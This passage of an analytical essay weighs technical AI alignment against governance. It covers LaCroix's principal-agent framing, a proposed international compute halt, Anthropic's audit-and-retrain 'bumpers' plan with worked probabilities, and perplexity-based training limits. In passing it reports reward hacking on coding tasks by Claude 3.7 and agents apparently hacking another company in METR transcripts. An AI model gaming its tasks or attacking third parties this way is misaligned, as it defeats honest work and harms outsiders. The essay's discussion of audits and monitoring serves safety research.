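Safety engineers have a broader reason to doubt that anyone can make AI safe one model at a time. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Nancy Leveson's work to AI, including her lesson that accidents involve the whole sociotechnical system of machines and the people and organisations around them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that an accident can happen even when no component fails.

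Predictive policing provides a simple case. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, and a program sends the only patrol to whichever district has more recorded crime. The first patrol happens to go north. It records the crime it sees there and none in the south, so the program sends every later patrol north as well. The police recorded crime accurately and the program followed its instructions, but all the recorded crime is in the north even though the south has just as much crime. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues that found this kind of runaway feedback.

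Groups of AI agents can also behave worse than their members. Großmann describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave. Organisations of several agents were better than single agents at achieving business goals, but worse by the constitution's ethical standards. The experiment doesn't show that aligned agents would form a misaligned group, because nobody established that the individual agents were aligned.

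LaCroix (2026) goes furthest in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concluding that alignment is fundamentally a governance problem. He borrows a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. An AI agent can be misaligned in three ways: its objective is a poor stand-in for what the principal wants, the principal can't tell what the agent is doing, or the agent serves some people at the expense of others. Fixing one of these doesn't fix the others. LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as AI becomes more general and affects more people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is one of the easier cases because its target is precise and few people's interests conflict over it.

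LaCroix reaches this conclusion partly by counting conflicts between people as part of alignment. Under the narrow definition, the developer's intentions are the target, so whether a model follows them is again a technical question. But another of his arguments also applies to the narrow definition. To measure exactly how far a model is from a complex goal, researchers would need a precise statement of the goal, and if they had one, they could train the model on it directly. He concludes that measuring misalignment is impossible in principle for sufficiently complex goals.

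LaCroix's argument seems too strong, because recognising a failure is often easier than specifying success. METR's investigators had no formula for what OpenAI wanted from its agents, but they could read the transcripts and see that OpenAI didn't want the agents to hack another company. The argument is more worrying for work that people can no longer judge by reading it.

### Is research optional without a law?

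The Counterfactual argues that "without legislation, every technical safety advance is effectively optional", and that people can still be in danger even if alignment succeeds completely. Its example is Maven, a military targeting system that it says killed 120 children in Minab, Iran. It says the system did exactly what its designers intended, and the failure was that no law governed how the military could use AI to choose targets. If that is right, better alignment research would not have prevented the deaths.

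Developers can ignore most alignment research, but they often use it, as with training on human feedback and OpenAI's new monitoring. They are most likely to ignore methods that have a high alignment tax and prevent harm to people other than their customers.

Legislation has limits too. A law can't require a method nobody has invented, and it may be hard to pass. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, which The Counterfactual cites, 24% of voters named AI as an important issue, compared with 84% for the cost of living.

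### The case for an international halt first

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think there is too little time to solve alignment unless governments stop AI development first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, someone else would catch up, perhaps in a couple of years.

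The agreement would ban anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

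The agreement would also restrict research on better training algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that progress in algorithms cuts the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what 3,888 do now (16 × 3⁵), so inspectors would have to monitor far smaller groups of chips.

Scher and colleagues also consider whether a short pause would be enough if AI could do the alignment research. They doubt it, because early human-level AIs may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The early AIs might also be misaligned. They argue that relying on automation would be an irresponsible gamble, though they don't claim it is certain to fail.

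The proposal puts governance first, but technical work would determine when the halt could end. Possible conditions for ending it include several years of success in solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. The restrictions could make those conditions harder to meet. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so a researcher with a new alignment technique might need an official's permission to try it. Researchers could still study existing models, but they couldn't train larger ones to test whether their techniques still worked.

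A long halt would therefore need officials who could tell alignment research from capabilities research. This is often difficult because some work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, is both. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose doesn't exist yet.

### Anthropic's bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay giving one Anthropic researcher's opinions, proposes a plan that looks almost entirely technical for aligning early AIs at about the level of human experts. It accepts that developers won't understand alignment well enough to get it right the first time, and recommends that they build many ways to catch a misaligned model and try again.

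| Step | What the developer does | Does it need a developer willing to lose time or change course? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | Trains a base model | No |
| 2. Fine-tuning | Trains the model to be helpful, harmless and honest | No, since customers want this anyway |
| 3. Audits | Checks for misalignment at several points during fine-tuning, using many methods | Yes, because thorough audits take time, staff and chips |
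| 4. Investigation | Looks for the cause of any warning sign | Yes, especially if the sign is ambiguous |
| 5. Rewinding | Returns to an earlier point and trains again differently | Yes, because it discards finished training |
| 6. Repetition | Continues until the audits find nothing, or changes plans if the model keeps failing in the same way | Yes, because it may have to abandon the model |
| 7. Monitoring | Watches the released model and returns to step 4 if it sees serious warning signs | Yes, because it may have to retrain a product that people are using |

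Five of the seven steps depend on the developer's willingness to lose time or change course. Anthropic went through a small version of the process with Claude 3.7. Audits of partly trained versions found reward hacking on coding tasks, and changes to the fine-tuning partly fixed it. The finished model still took frustrating shortcuts, but Anthropic decided it was worth releasing on balance.

The essay warns that repeating the process puts pressure on the audits. If a developer keeps retraining until a model passes, it may end up with one that is merely good at passing. Suppose each attempt independently has a chance a of producing an aligned model, that aligned models always pass, and that the audits catch a misaligned model with probability d. The developer stops at the first model that passes. The chance that this model is misaligned is:

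(1 − a)(1 − d) / (a + (1 − a)(1 − d))

| Chance that each attempt is aligned (a) | Misaligned models caught (d) | Average attempts before one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 2 | 9% |
| 5% | 90% | 7 | 66% |
| 5% | 99% | 17 | 16% |

When alignment is hard, audits that catch 99% of misaligned models instead of 90% cut the risk from 66% to 16%, but the developer needs about ten more attempts. If each takes two weeks, that is a delay of about 20 weeks. The audits' catch rate is a technical fact, but whether a developer accepts the delay depends on its managers, its rivals and the law. These numbers leave out what the developer learns from each failure, which should make later attempts more successful, according to the essay.

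The essay acknowledges this dependence. If aligning a human-level AI turns out to be very slow and expensive, the plan works only if competition and regulation allow developers to take as long as they need. The essay also says that investigating a warning sign more deeply is wiser when other developers aren't taking much greater risks.

Institutions also influenced the choice of plan in the essay. It says a thorough understanding of alignment would be ideal but could easily take many years, which developers can't count on having in a competitive industry with little regulation. If governments guaranteed a ten-year slowdown, a larger share of the same researchers might reasonably work on the deeper science. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. According to The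 Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

### What governance needs from technical work

Governance also depends on technical work. A regulator can require a model to pass a test only if somebody has invented a good one, and rivals can agree on a limit only if they can measure what it restricts.

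Small technical details can hinder a governance proposal such as Pachocki's, which would base limits on perplexity. Perplexity is usually averaged over tokens, the pieces of text a model reads. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token.

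Suppose Alder's and Birch's models are equally good at predicting the same text of 6,000 characters. The sum of −ln p is 1,050 for both models, but Alder's splits the text into 1,500 tokens and Birch's into 2,000:

Alder: 1,050 / 1,500 = 0.70 per token

Birch: 1,050 / 2,000 = 0.525 per token

A lower score is supposed to mean a more capable model, so a limit of 0.6 would stop Birch and let Alder continue. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models 0.175. This solves the problem of tokens, but the measure still ignores reinforcement learning, which is a larger problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in response to OpenAI's and argued that a complete system of limits would need to make up for the measure's drawbacks.

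Lifting Pachocki's limits would also depend on research. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific technical milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Without progress on monitoring, they would have to stop indefinitely or break the promise.

Verification tools can make an agreement easier to accept. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to AI chips. If the chips had tamper-resistant devices that showed whether they were training a new model or only running an existing one, countries would need fewer inspections and could allow more harmless uses. Governance needs many kinds of technical work besides alignment research, including work on devices like these, which wouldn't make any AI better aligned.

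Cheaper alignment methods reduce the need for enforcement. In the earlier example, Alder was willing to pay $50 million for a method that made its models less deceptive. If a regulator catches half of the companies that don't use the method, the smallest fine that would change Alder's decision is:

fine = (cost of the method − $50 million) / 0.5

Getting developers to adopt a safety method that costs $100 million would require a fine of $100 million. The required fine would fall to $40 million for a $70 million method, and a $40 million method would need no fine. Research that lowers the cost of safety methods can therefore partly substitute for a stricter law, unless developers respond to the extra safety by releasing more dangerous systems.

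### Inseparable, or only useful to each other?

Without a ban, the chance that an alignment method prevents a disaster is roughly the chance that it works multiplied by the chance that developers use it. Suppose research raises the chance that the method works from 60% to 90%. If there is a 10% chance that developers use it, the chance of preventing the disaster rises by only 3 percentage points, from 6% to 9%. If there is a 90% chance that they use it, the chance rises by 27 points, from 54% to 81%. Economists would call better methods and wider use complements, because each is worth more when the other is present.

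Technical alignment and governance complement each other, but people can still work on them separately. Researchers can improve a method while the law stays the same, and legislators can require audits before anyone has perfected them. Someone deciding where to work or give money should consider which of the two is weaker and easier to improve, and the answer may be different for deception than for cyberattacks.

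Technical alignment and governance are hardest to separate when someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough. An audit might find a 16% chance that a model is misaligned. Further experiments can't determine whether that risk is acceptable, because the answer depends on what a failure would do, who would suffer from it, and whether they had any say. LaCroix is right that people then have to ask whether the model is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost".
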